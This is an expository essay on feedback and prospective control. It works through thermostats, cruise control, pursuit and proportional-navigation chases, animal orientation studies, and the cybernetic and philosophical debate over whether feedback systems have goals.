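# Reactive and Prospective Control: How Systems Reach Goals With and Without Representing Them

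## Feedback control and what it means to look ahead

A feedback controller sets its next action according to the measured effect of its past actions. A thermostat turns the heating on or off according to the room's temperature, and a car's cruise control adjusts the throttle according to the car's speed. Engineers use feedback in aircraft, chemical plants and the internet, and it also occurs throughout nature, in single organisms and in ecosystems. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, developed in the 1940s around the idea that feedback loops might explain how a purely physical system can pursue a goal.

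A goal lies in the future, yet it seems to shape what happens now, even though physical causes work only from the past. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* says that a Newtonian scientist would find the influence of a state that does not yet exist unscientific, even mystical. In people, the familiar explanation is that a thought of the goal comes first. Someone planning a journey to Lisbon has the arrival in mind before starting to pack. But a heat-seeking missile can reach its target without representing the collision. Its sensor detects the direction of a hot engine, and its fins correct the course repeatedly as the engine moves, until the two collide.

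Both systems reach their goals, but only the traveller seems to have the arrival in mind. The difference may lie in how the two systems work, or only in how people like to describe them. To decide between these, we need to know what happens inside a feedback loop and what looking ahead would add to it.

### The parts of a feedback loop

Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors and a room is at 17 °C, with its thermostat set to 20 °C. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the loop keeps near a certain value. That value, 20 °C, is the set point, and the difference between the two is the error, which starts at three degrees. Because the thermostat's sensor reads below the set point, a switch closes and starts the boiler. The room warms as long as the boiler supplies heat faster than the walls lose it. The switch might open at 20.5 °C, stopping the boiler, and close again at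 19.5 °C. The temperature keeps rising and falling around 20 °C while the cold lasts, though no part of the loop calculates how warm the room will be in an hour.

A dial makes the set point a separate signal that anyone can change. In general, though, the set point is the value at which the loop stops correcting, and a material's properties can determine it. In a car's cooling system, the set point is the temperature at which a pellet of wax melts, expands, and opens the valve to the radiator. No part of the car holds a record of that temperature. A loop can also maintain a steady relation to a moving object. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which must constantly change course to suppress every deviation from its goal because the target aircraft keeps moving.

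Gain is how strongly the system corrects for a given error. The thermostat above has only two responses, on and off, so the idea is easier to see with a heater whose output varies smoothly. Suppose that the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and that the heater supplies K watts for every degree of error. The room settles at the temperature T at which the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

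K(20 − T) = 100(T − 5), which gives an error of 20 − T = 1500/(K + 100).

The room settles at 17.5 °C with a gain of 500 watts per degree, at 19 °C with 1,400 and at 19.5 °C with 2,900. More gain brings the room closer to the set point but never all the way, because this heater would give no heat at zero error. Engineers usually remove the remaining error by adding an integral term, which accumulates the error over time and raises the output until the room reaches the set point.

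Raising a controller's gain, the size of its correction relative to the error, can make the error grow. Suppose a shower is 2 degrees too cold, and the bather turns the tap, waits for the effect, and turns it again. If each turn changes the temperature by one and a half times the error, the water goes from 2 degrees too cold to 1 degree too hot, then to half a degree too cold, and the swings die away. If each turn changes it by two and a half times the error, the water goes from 2 degrees too cold to 3 degrees too hot, then to 4.5 degrees too cold, and the swings grow. In both cases the bather always turns the tap in the right direction, but the swings occur because each correction is too large.

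All of these corrections are negative feedback because they oppose the error, whereas positive feedback adds to it. If a thermostat were wired backwards, it would turn on the heat when the room was too warm, making the room even warmer. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, describes the same effect in a public-address system. Sound from the loudspeakers re-enters the microphone, and if the amplifier is turned up too far, the system squeals.

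A feedback loop controls what its sensor measures, which may not be what people care about. One of the textbook's authors had new ovens installed against a wall with the thermostat on the other side. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, the heating shuts off, and his study gets cold. People can make the same mistake. Pearson describes a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the employee holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

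### Acting without correction

The alternative to feedback is open-loop action, in which the controller does not use the result. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes this as "make a plan and execute it". A boiler on a timer works this way, and so does a dart once it has left the hand.

The textbook's cruise-control example quantifies the difference between open-loop and feedback control. At around 65 mph, one degree of throttle changes the car's speed by 10 mph, and a 1 per cent uphill slope reduces it by 5 mph. An open-loop controller sets the throttle, in degrees, to the desired speed divided by ten. If the desired speed is 65 mph, the car does exactly 65 on a level road, but 60 on a 1 per cent slope and 55 on a 2 per cent slope, because the controller does not respond to the slope. A feedback controller instead sets the throttle to ten times the difference between desired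 and actual speed. If r is the desired speed and w is the slope in per cent, the actual speed is (100r − 5w)/101. A 1 per cent slope then slows the car by about a twentieth of a mile per hour, 101 times less than with open-loop control.

Feedback leaves a small error on the level road, where the feedback car does 64.4 mph and the open-loop car does the intended 65. The open-loop car is more accurate there only because somebody measured the engine beforehand and matched the throttle setting to it. If the engine later loses a tenth of its power, so that a degree of throttle gives 9 mph, the open-loop car slows to 58.5 mph, while the feedback car slows by less than 0.1 mph.

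Open-loop action relies on knowledge gathered in advance, but it doesn't require foresight. A boiler on a timer runs open-loop, and nothing inside it represents the future temperature of the house. A controller can also look ahead while using feedback, as a driver does when he plans a route and changes it on meeting a closed road. A controller uses feedback if it is wired to receive the results of its actions, but whether it looks ahead depends on what its inner states represent.

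### Reacting, forecasting and choosing

In reactive control, a rule determines the action from present or just-past input, and no inner state stands for a future state. Pearson's everyday example is driving in fog so thick that the driver can see only the road immediately in front of the car. The driver turns left when the white line drifts left and right when it drifts right, and can slowly follow a winding road this way without any idea of the next bend.

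Prospective control uses an inner state that represents a future state. It has two grades, which differ in the role the future state plays.

The more modest grade is forecast-guided control, which means steering by an estimate of where the target or the body will be, or of where it is now, before the senses have registered it. A footballer does this when passing into the space a running team-mate is about to reach. So does someone steering a toy car over a delayed video link, who has to estimate where the car is now and act on that. Machines can do it too. Demand for electricity follows a well-known daily cycle, so a power station can raise the steam in its boiler before the evening peak.

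Márquez, Lemus and Treviño (2026), in *Preventing late corrections reveals anticipatory motor control*, looked for forecasting in people intercepting a moving target. Sixty students watched a dot fall along a curved path for just over four seconds and moved a cursor along the bottom of the screen to meet it. In some blocks of trials, dot and cursor stayed in view but the cursor stopped responding for the last 167 to 833 milliseconds of the fall, so late corrections had no effect. The researchers compared the cursor's position at each moment with the dot's current position and with the place where it would land. With longer freezes, people missed more often, but they also moved towards the landing place earlier, before the freeze began. This is what we would expect if people forecast, but it does not quite prove an inner forecast. Márquez and Treviño (2026) point out in *Mechanisms of Visuomotor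 Interception* that a path that looks predictive can also come from a rule that keeps some present quantity steady and represents no future state.

Outcome-guided choice is more demanding, because the system must select an action on the basis of a represented outcome, that outcome's current value, and the action's power to bring it about. Suppose someone walks to a café because the walk will end in a cup of coffee. News that the coffee machine has broken should keep them at home, since walking there no longer leads to coffee. Having just drunk three cups should do the same, since coffee is no longer worth the walk. A person who sets off regardless may be acting from habit. The traveller bound for Lisbon passes this kind of test by cancelling the ticket when the wedding there is called off.

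A system can forecast without making a choice. The footballer has to estimate where his team-mate will be in order to pass to him, but he can make that estimate without considering whether passing is better than shooting. If he passed because he compared what each would lead to, he also made an outcome-guided choice.

The lower boundary is less clear. Many industrial controllers have a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing, so that a heater eases off in a fast-warming room that is still below its set point. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary from an engineering textbook on feedback, describes this as "anticipatory feedback" that predicts future error. By the definition above, it is still reactive. The engineer anticipated the rise in temperature when choosing the rule, so the controller can reduce the heat using only the recent rate of warming, without an inner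 state that represents the future temperature.

### Four things a system might represent

People often conflate several things when they say that a system "represents its goal". Consider a woman running for a bus. She can see that the bus is at the traffic lights, which is the target's current position. She may expect it to be at the stop in half a minute, which is the target's future position. She wants to be on board, which is the goal state, the state of affairs her running is directed towards. She may also judge that cutting across the car park would get her to the stop just in time, which is the outcome of a possible action.

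A person can have some of these without the others. A tourist watching the bus can correctly predict when it will reach the stop without wanting to board it. The woman can want to be on board without knowing whether the car park has a way through. Being on the bus is also a different kind of thing from the bus itself, because it is a state of affairs that may never come about, whereas the bus is an object that exists whether or not she catches it.

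The distinction between representing a target and representing a goal matters most for simple machines. A heat-seeking missile's sensor produces a signal that varies with the direction of the aircraft's hot engine, so the signal arguably represents where the aircraft is now. But this does not show that anything in the missile represents where the aircraft will be in two seconds, the collision, or what would happen if the missile turned the other way. Evidence that a system represents its target is easy to mistake for evidence that it represents its goal. A further problem is what an inner state must do to represent anything at all. Even a thermostat's dial makes this hard to answer, because it is set to a temperature that the room does not yet have.

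### Two meanings of "prospective control"

In the scientific literature, "prospective control" has nearly the opposite meaning. It is a standard term in ecological psychology, the school that grew from the work of the American psychologist James Gibson. This school explains skilled action by the information available to the senses, without inner models. A short paper by Kim and Effken (2001) states this position in its title, *Ecological information and prospective control without mental representation*.

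In *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control*, Bingham (2021) accepts that a future state cannot directly determine the actions that lead to it. The popular solution is to suppose that a description of the goal inside the agent causes those actions. Gibson instead looked for something in the present light that already specifies what is coming. The best-known example is tau, the size of an approaching object's image divided by the rate at which the image is growing. For an object of width s at distance d, approaching at speed v, the image's angle is roughly s/d and grows at the rate sv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, the time until contact if the speed stays constant, so the observer does not need to know the distance or the speed. For example, an image 2 degrees across and growing by half a degree per second means contact in four seconds.

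Ledouit, Casanova and colleagues (2013), in *Prospective Control in Catching*, use the usual distinction in ecological psychology: control is predictive when it relies on an estimate of where and when contact will happen, and prospective when current information continuously guides the movement. Their experiment provides evidence that the distinction matters. Participants slid a stylus along the bottom edge of a screen to meet descending balls. They moved differently for balls that reached the same spot after the same time but from different starting points. The more slanted the approach, the further the stylus still was from the meeting place 400 milliseconds before the ball arrived. If participants had been moving toward an accurately predicted place and time, their movements should have been the same in every case. The effect persisted when the researchers bent the paths slightly to cancel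 people's errors in extrapolating a line.

By the definitions given earlier, prospective control in this ecological sense is reactive control, because present input determines the movement and no inner state represents the future contact. What ecological psychologists call predictive control is forecast-guided control. A brain signal that tracks tau is arguably a small forecast itself, since its value gives the time to contact, but that depends on whether the signal represents the contact or only triggers the braking.

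Some research still follows the ecological usage. Jang (2026), in *Predictive and prospective control strategies of elite batters during interception tasks*, contrasts the two kinds of control this way. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Prospective control (psychology)* uses a looser definition, control "based on information about future events", which could cover either sense. In *Visuomotor predictors of interception*, Márquez and Treviño (2024) wrote that prospective control does not explicitly predict the point of collision, but their 2026 review describes prospective signals as anticipating future states and contrasts them with feedback. Neither usage concerns outcome-guided choice, since the people in these experiments have already agreed to go after the ball or the dot.

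## How a homing system reaches its target by feedback alone

A homing system moves towards a target by turning in response to what its sensors currently detect. Reaching a lamp this way takes very little machinery, and many small animals do it. Catching a moving target is harder, because when the chase begins the target is not yet at the place where the pursuer will meet it.

### Comparing two sensors, or two moments

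An animal with a light sensor on each side of its head can find a lamp by turning towards the brighter side. Once both sides receive the same amount of light, it is facing the lamp and can walk straight ahead. Staddon, in *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, a textbook chapter on animal behaviour, puts this into two equations. If θ is the angle between the animal's heading and the direction of a distant lamp, the difference in light between the sensors is

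x = A sin θ,

where A grows with the distance between the sensors. The animal turns at a rate proportional to that difference:

dθ/dt = −Bx.

B is the gain. The animal stops turning when x is zero, which happens when it faces either the lamp or directly away from it. If it faces away, the slightest wobble starts a turn that brings it round to face the lamp. An animal with damaged legs has a smaller B, so it takes longer to turn but ends up facing the same way.

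Randel, Asadulina and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation*, traced the circuit that a marine worm larva uses to compare the light on its two sides. They found 71 neurons on the path from the eyes to the muscles: 21 light-sensing cells, 42 cells in between and 8 that drive the muscles. When the light on the two sides differs, the circuit bends the body and the larva turns.

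Disabling one of two sensors shows whether an animal depends on comparing them. Staddon describes animals with one eye covered that turn in circles under an overhead light, because turning can never balance the two sides. *Do Haematophagous Bugs Assess Skin Surface Temperature to Detect Blood Vessels?* (Ferreira, Lazzari and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar test on a bloodsucking bug that uses its antennae to find veins by their warmth. Bugs with both antennae aimed their first bites at a heated wire. Bugs with one antenna missed, and mostly bit on the side of the remaining antenna. Bugs with neither did not respond.

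An animal can also compare readings from the same sensor at different times. A maggot that avoids light swings its head from side to side and crawls toward the side where the light was dimmer. Swimming bacteria compare current conditions with those a few seconds earlier, according to *Twists and turns*, a review of forty years of research on how they swim. They keep going a little longer when conditions are improving and stop a little sooner when they are getting worse. This requires a short memory but no prediction.

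Whether a bacterium does better by comparing concentrations over time or along its body depends on its speed. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* (Wheeler, Foster and Durham, 2024) notes that a swimming bacterium covers tens of body lengths in the second or so it takes to respond. A bacterium crawling on a surface takes about a minute to respond and moves less than a fifth of its length in that time, so it would detect very little by comparing concentrations over time. In the paper's experiments, crawling cells ignored a food chemical that became weaker or stronger over time but responded to differences in concentration along their bodies.

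Some animals find the source of a smell both by comparing successive sniffs and by comparing their two nostrils. Catania (2017) reports in *Behavioral pieces of neuroethological puzzles* that a common mole with one nostril plugged veered towards the open side but still found the food. He thinks successive sniffs guide the mole from a distance, and that comparing the nostrils helps close to the food, where the smell changes steeply.

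An animal can closely match one of these rules and still do more than follow it. In *Robustness and plasticity in Drosophila heat avoidance*, Simões, Levy and colleagues (2021) built a simulated vehicle with two heat sensors wired to two motors. The vehicle nearly reproduced how fruit flies turn back from a hot floor, where their antennae differ in temperature by up to a degree. But the real flies also learned quickly from experience, which the vehicle could not do.

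### Two steering rules for a moving target

The line of sight is the straight line from pursuer to target. *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller* (Fabian, Sumner and colleagues, 2018) compares rules that use this line in different ways.

In pure pursuit, the pursuer turns at a rate proportional to the angle between its heading and the line of sight. If that angle is δ, then

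turn rate = kδ,

where k is the gain and the turn is always towards the target. This is nearly the same as the light-seeking rule above, since sin θ is close to θ for small angles. A pursuer that turns strongly enough is always heading for the place where the target is now.

In proportional navigation, the pursuer's turn rate is a constant times the rotation rate of the line of sight:

dγ/dt = N dλ/dt.

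Here γ is the pursuer's heading and λ is the direction of the line of sight, both measured against a fixed direction such as compass north. The rule does not include the angle between heading and target, so a pursuer pointing well to one side of its target makes no correction as long as the line of sight is not rotating.

Researchers have fitted both rules to animals. *Visual versus visual-inertial guidance in hawks pursuing terrestrial targets* lists honeybees and tiger beetles under pure pursuit, and falcons and bats under proportional navigation.

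### Why a constant bearing means collision

Sailors learn to worry about another ship that stays on the same compass bearing as it gets closer. Suppose the other ship lies to the north-east, and ten minutes later it is nearer but still to the north-east. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide.

This follows from splitting the other ship's motion relative to ours into a part along the line of sight and a part across it. The part across equals the distance between the ships multiplied by the rate at which the line rotates. If the line isn't rotating, there is no motion across it, so the other ship is moving either straight towards us or straight away, and it must be towards us because the distance is shrinking. If the distance is now R and shrinks at a steady speed C, the ships meet after a time R/C.

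The argument depends on measuring the bearing against a fixed frame. A sailor who turns her head sees the other ship slide across her view, although its bearing has not changed. A turning pursuer has the same problem. Fabian and colleagues note that it can recover the true change in bearing by adding its own rotation to the movement it sees. *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly* acknowledges that it is less clear how animals do this.

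Under proportional navigation, a pursuer changes course until the bearing to its target is constant. Sailors treat a constant bearing to an approaching ship as a warning of collision and change course to break it.

### A chase worked through

Suppose a target is 100 m due north of a pursuer and moving east at 10 m/s. The pursuer moves at 20 m/s and starts facing the target.

Under ideal pure pursuit, it points exactly at the target throughout. Chashchina and Silagadze (2007), in *The dog-and-rabbit chase problem as an exercise in introductory kinematics*, give the time to capture for this kind of start. If L is the starting distance, V the pursuer's speed and u the target's speed, then

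T = LV/(V² − u²) = (100 × 20)/(400 − 100) ≈ 6.7 seconds.

The formula follows from two facts about the chase. Let α be the angle between the pursuer's heading and the target's direction of travel. The gap closes at a rate V − u cos α, which must add up to L over the chase. The pursuer must also travel as far east as the target does, so the total of V cos α over the chase must equal uT. Substituting the second fact into the first gives VT − u²T/V = L, and solving for T gives the formula.

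The pursuer's path curves through a right angle and ends directly behind the target. The pursuer must turn faster as it gets closer, from about 6 degrees per second at the start to 23 at the end. A pursuer no faster than its target would never reach it, and at equal speeds it would end up trailing about 50 m behind.

A straight collision course is quicker. The pursuer must aim far enough ahead of the target that their eastward speeds match. The lead angle φ, between the pursuer's heading and the line of sight, therefore satisfies 20 sin φ = 10, so φ is 30 degrees. The pursuer's speed along the line of sight is 20 cos 30°, or 17.3 m/s, which closes the gap in about 5.8 seconds. They meet 58 m east of where the target started.

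Anyone choosing this course in advance would have to know the target's speed and heading. To mark the meeting point on a map, they would also need the distance to the target.

Proportional navigation reaches nearly the same result without any of these figures. Suppose that N is 3 and that the pursuer again starts out facing the target, with no lead at all. The target's motion makes the line of sight rotate eastwards at 5.7 degrees per second, so the pursuer turns eastwards at three times that rate. Solving the equations of motion gives the rest of the chase:

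| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Rotation of line of sight (degrees per second) | Heading (degrees east of north) | Lead (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 4.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | 62 | 3.3 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 46 | 2.2 | 36 | 24 |
| 4 | 30 | 1.2 | 41 | 27 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.4 | 43 | 29 |

The system reaches the target after about 6.0 seconds, 0.2 seconds later than on the perfect course and 0.7 seconds sooner than under pure pursuit. The lead settles at 29 degrees instead of 30 because the line of sight has turned 14 degrees by then, so the target no longer crosses it at a right angle.

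The lead builds up because the heading turns three times as fast as the line of sight. As the lead grows, more of the pursuer's speed goes into matching the target's sideways motion, so the line of sight rotates more slowly and the pursuer turns more slowly. When the line of sight stops rotating, the pursuer stops turning and, by the constant-bearing argument, is on a collision course. If the target swerves, the line of sight starts to rotate again and the pursuer resumes turning.

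The constant N has to be large enough for this to work well. If ω is the rotation rate of the line of sight, R the distance and C the speed at which the gap is closing, then for a target on a steady course

R dω/dt = (2C − NV cos φ) ω.

The 2C term speeds up the rotation, because the same sideways drift swings the line faster at close range. The other term comes from the pursuer's turning, which slows the rotation. At the start of this chase, C and V cos φ are both 20 m/s, so the bracket is negative (40 − 60) and the rotation decays. If N were less than 2, the rotation would speed up at first.

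The boundary is exact for a stationary target because C always equals V cos φ. With N at 2, the rotation rate therefore stays constant and the pursuer follows an arc of a circle. Brighton, Kloepper and colleagues (2022), in *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points*, used this property to model hawks turning into a swarm of bats.

When N is 1, the heading turns exactly as fast as the line of sight, so the pursuer's initial lead stays fixed. With no initial lead, the pursuer would repeat the pure pursuit. A larger N straightens the path sooner, but it also magnifies every error in the measured rotation and can make the pursuer weave from side to side if the correction comes late. The blowfly paper gives 1 to 5 as the usual range, with small values better among obstacles or against a target that dodges.

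### What the system has to sense, and what it need not store

A system that uses pure pursuit has to sense the angle between its heading and the target. An eye fixed in the front of the head may be enough if the animal moves in the direction it faces. A system that uses proportional navigation has to sense how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating, which usually means sensing its own rotation too. Both systems must also be able to steer and to move fast enough to close the distance to the target.

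The pursuer does not have to store its distance from the target, because neither rule includes that distance. It could start 50 m away with the same settings.

The rules do not include the target's speed either. If the target in the example moved at 5 m/s, a pursuer with the same N would settle at a lead of about 14 degrees instead of 29. The lead is smaller because the line of sight rotates more slowly, and the pursuer does not need to identify the cause of the slower rotation.

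Deviated pursuit would require more knowledge. The pursuer stores a fixed lead angle and keeps its heading that far ahead of the target, so a suitable angle has to be chosen in advance. Fabian and colleagues think this could suit male hoverflies, which chase females of a predictable size, but not flies that hunt prey of many sizes. A pursuer with a fixed lead can also end up spiraling around a target that stops, as *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons* explains.

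The system does not store the meeting point anywhere. In the worked chase, that point is about 60 m east of where the target started, and an observer could mark it on a map. But no signal in the pursuer has to correspond to that place, and if the target swerves, the meeting point moves without the pursuer having to update anything.

The system also does not need to represent hitting the target, because it follows the same steering rule in the last metre as in the first. If it must do something else on contact, such as bite, a touch sensor can trigger that action.

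Some knowledge goes into choosing N, but the pursuer does not need that knowledge, just as a heater that reduces its output when the room warms quickly does not need its engineer's foresight. An engineer can test several values of N and keep the best, and natural selection can do something similar over many generations.

### What this kind of steering cannot do

A homing system follows whatever drives its sensor. The flies that Fabian and colleagues filmed were chasing silvered beads on a fishing line. In *The cation channel TRPA1 tunes mosquito thermotaxis to host temperatures*, Corfas and Vosshall (2015) heated a plate to 40 °C twelve times over more than two and a half hours, in a cage supplied with carbon dioxide. The mosquitoes kept coming to the plate with no sign of a fading response, although they never got blood from it.

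Requiring several signals at once makes a system less likely to pursue a false target, but doesn't rule it out. Chandel, DeBeaubien and colleagues (2024), in *Thermal infrared directs host-seeking behaviour in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes*, found that carbon dioxide, human odour or infrared heat alone drew little or no response. When they supplied carbon dioxide and the smell of a worn glove, the mosquitoes gathered on the side facing a plate at skin temperature and pushed their mouthparts through the mesh, although no person was there. The mosquitoes lost this preference when the researchers blocked the infrared.

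Two equal sources can steer an animal towards the empty space between them. Staddon describes pill-bugs, which are small crustaceans, walking towards a pair of lamps. They often headed for the gap, where the light on their two sides was equal, and turned to one lamp only when they got close.

A homing pursuer that loses its signal and holds its last heading can no longer correct its course, so it is acting open-loop, like a thrown dart. If the signal disappeared three seconds into the worked chase, with 46 m still to go, a pursuer using proportional navigation would pass about 5 m from the target. One using pure pursuit would miss by about 23 m, because it would still be heading for where the target was when the signal disappeared. If the signal disappeared at five seconds instead, the pursuer using proportional navigation would miss by about 10 cm, because by then its heading is almost right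 for the meeting point, though it has never estimated where that is.

Animals often have another routine to use when homing fails. The bugs in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues got no blood from the hot wire, and after several attempts they also began biting on either side of it. On real skin, this might find a vein they had narrowly missed. The comparison between the antennae would not produce this extra routine.

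A pursuer that follows a homing rule also cannot take a detour that increases its error at first. Suppose a wall stands between the pursuer and a stationary lamp. The pursuer can see the lamp over the wall, and the wall has a gap some way to the right. To reach the gap, the pursuer would have to turn away from the lamp. Under pure pursuit, the further it turned, the harder the rule would turn it back, so it would end up pressed against the wall.

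Experimenters have misled maggots in a similar way. The maggots were trying to get away from a light, but a second light came on only when they faced the darker direction, so they crawled towards the brighter end. Staddon explains that each turn improved their situation for the moment, and without a longer memory they could not discover that it was getting worse overall.

Another rule can get the pursuer past the wall. If it turned right whenever it touched something and then kept the wall on its left until it reached the gap, it could go through and start homing again. It would make this detour using only its present sensations, without any inner state that represented the far side of the wall.

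## Whether a feedback system has a goal

A homing missile can hit an aircraft without storing the meeting point or representing the collision. Whether hitting the aircraft is the missile's goal depends on what it takes to have a goal. The early cyberneticists and several later philosophers of science thought that a system has a goal if it shows the right pattern of behaviour. Critics replied that behaviour alone does not determine which goal a system has, or whether it has one.

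### The 1943 classification

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow set out to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. Their essay came out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

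The three men studied an object from outside, by its output and by how that output depends on its input, and they ignored its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They split behaviour into active and passive, then split the active kind again, and continued in this way:

| Division | What decides it | Examples from the essay |
|---|---|---|
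| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether we may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel and a clock are not |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | A machine steering by a moving light uses feedback; a striking snake does not |
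| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates the target's path | A cat chasing a mouse predicts; an amoeba following a source does not |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The torpedo's goal is contact with the ship. A clock has no such final condition, although its maker had a purpose in building it. People use guns for a purpose, but they can also fire them at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how a gun works.

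Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They thought scientists had rejected teleology mainly because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect. A torpedo that turns in response to its present error needs no such cause.

The snake's strike is a harder case for them. It is too fast for the snake's eyes to guide, so it is an open-loop movement, yet they counted it as purposeful. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They explained that signals from the goal must arrive at some time, and the snake receives them before it strikes. But a signal that arrives only before the movement cannot carry information about an error in it, so they were using "feedback" much more broadly than usual.

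"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" grades prediction by how many paths the animal or machine must foresee. A cat chasing a mouse makes a first-order prediction because it must foresee only the mouse's path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target must also foresee the stone's path, and archery requires prediction of a still higher order. The paper's evidence that the cat predicts is that it runs towards a place ahead of the mouse. However, a pursuer using proportional navigation also ends up heading in front of its target, without extrapolating the target's path. An observer who records only the cat's path may therefore be unable to tell whether the cat is predicting.

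### Taylor's criticism and the reply

Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition of purpose depends on the words "may be interpreted", which they admitted were vague. They defended the concept by pointing to voluntary action. A person who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscles follow without further instruction. They called this a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. This is a good reason to believe that humans have purposes, but a torpedo performs no voluntary acts, so the case for its purpose has to rest on how it behaves.

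Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the essay's definitions. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, a still object behaves whenever things move around it. The essay also never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means any mutual relationship. The definition is then so broad that we could call a neighbour's pond the goal of a firework rocket, since the rocket supplies its own energy and ends up in a definite spatial relation to the pond. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

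In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that a critic seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. *The Things We Do*, a book on feedback and behaviour, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road. They saw no important difference, for the analysis of the car's behaviour, between a human driver and a mechanism that steers by its own sensors.

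They also denied that a machine's goal is whatever its designer intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their example of a weapon whose organisation makes it kill innocent people against its designer's wishes. This answers part of Taylor's doubt, because the weapon's behaviour can differ from the designer's purpose. It leaves open how to describe the weapon's goal, since "innocent people" is an observer's description and the weapon may only be following warmth.

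In a rejoinder, Taylor tied purpose to a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about, though he allowed that both may be unconscious. This account is close to outcome-guided choice, and it excludes the torpedo. He added that the cybernetic idea was not new, since the American philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917 and had discussed the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

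### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers tried to replace "may be interpreted" with something an experimenter could check. The best known are Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, who published their accounts between 1950 and 1961. Tugby reduces their shared ideas to two properties of behaviour. Behaviour is plastic with respect to an outcome if the system reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates when something would otherwise prevent the outcome, at least within a certain range of disturbances. A hunting falcon's behaviour has both properties, because the falcon heads for its prey from wherever it starts and adjusts its flight if the prey runs.

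The thermostat example shows how to measure persistence. With a gain of 2,900 watts per degree and an outdoor temperature of 5 °C, the room settles at 19.5 °C and the heater supplies 1,450 watts. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, the heater's output rises to about 2,420 watts and the room cools by only a third of a degree. If the heater were stuck at 1,450 watts, the room would cool to 9.5 °C.

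Sommerhoff called this kind of match "directive correlation". The system's action suits the circumstances, and if they had been different, the action would have changed so that the outcome still followed.

On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on how it works now, whatever its history. The system doesn't need desires or a designer. A missile assembled by accident in a scrapyard would have the same goal as one built in a factory.

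### An argument for goals without representation

If plasticity and persistence are enough for a goal, there is a short argument that a system can have a goal without representing it:

1. A system has an outcome as its goal if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome.
2. Some feedback systems behave in this way, as a homing pursuer does with respect to reaching its target.
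3. In some of those systems, no inner state stands for the outcome.
4. Therefore, some systems have goals that they do not represent.

The homing rules described earlier support the claims about feedback systems, although what makes an inner state represent something is a large, separate question. Most of the problems are in the opening premise.

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and comes back if someone pushes it, but few people would say that it has a goal. The example seems to refute the view that a system has a goal whenever it reaches the same state from different starting points and returns there after being disturbed.

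The equation for the heated room makes the problem sharper. Let e be the difference between the room's temperature and the temperature at which it settles, and let H be the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. Then

H de/dt = −(K + 100)e,

where K is the heater's gain and 100 is the heat that leaks through the walls, in watts per degree. If K is zero, because there is no heater, the room still returns to its resting temperature after every disturbance. That temperature is now the temperature outdoors, and nobody thinks that an empty shed has the goal of being as cold as the garden.

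The 1943 classification excludes the marble at the first step, since the marble supplies none of the energy for its motion. But it excludes soaring birds for the same reason, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose either.

Nagel gave a better answer by requiring that the variables be independent, so that the compensating part could in principle take any value whatever the disturbance. A heater can run at full power in a hot room, for example, and will do so if someone cuts the sensor's wire. The marble fails this requirement because the force on it depends by physical law on its position, with no separate link that could be cut. The missile meets the requirement because its fins can take any angle whatever the direction of the target, and only the link from the sensor makes them take the right one. With Nagel's requirement added, the marble is no longer a counterexample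 to the argument.

### Goals that nobody reaches

Some goals involve things that do not exist. Expeditions searched for El Dorado, the city of gold, and their goal was to find it. Because the city did not exist, no explorer could reach a definite correlation in space with it, and no signals from it could correct an explorer's course.

A system can also have a goal that it never reaches. A machine that overcorrects may swing ever more widely around a light and never touch it. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. When such a patient tries to drink a glass of water, the hand swings more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Critics of Braithwaite complained that his account recognised only goals that systems of the same kind had been seen to reach.

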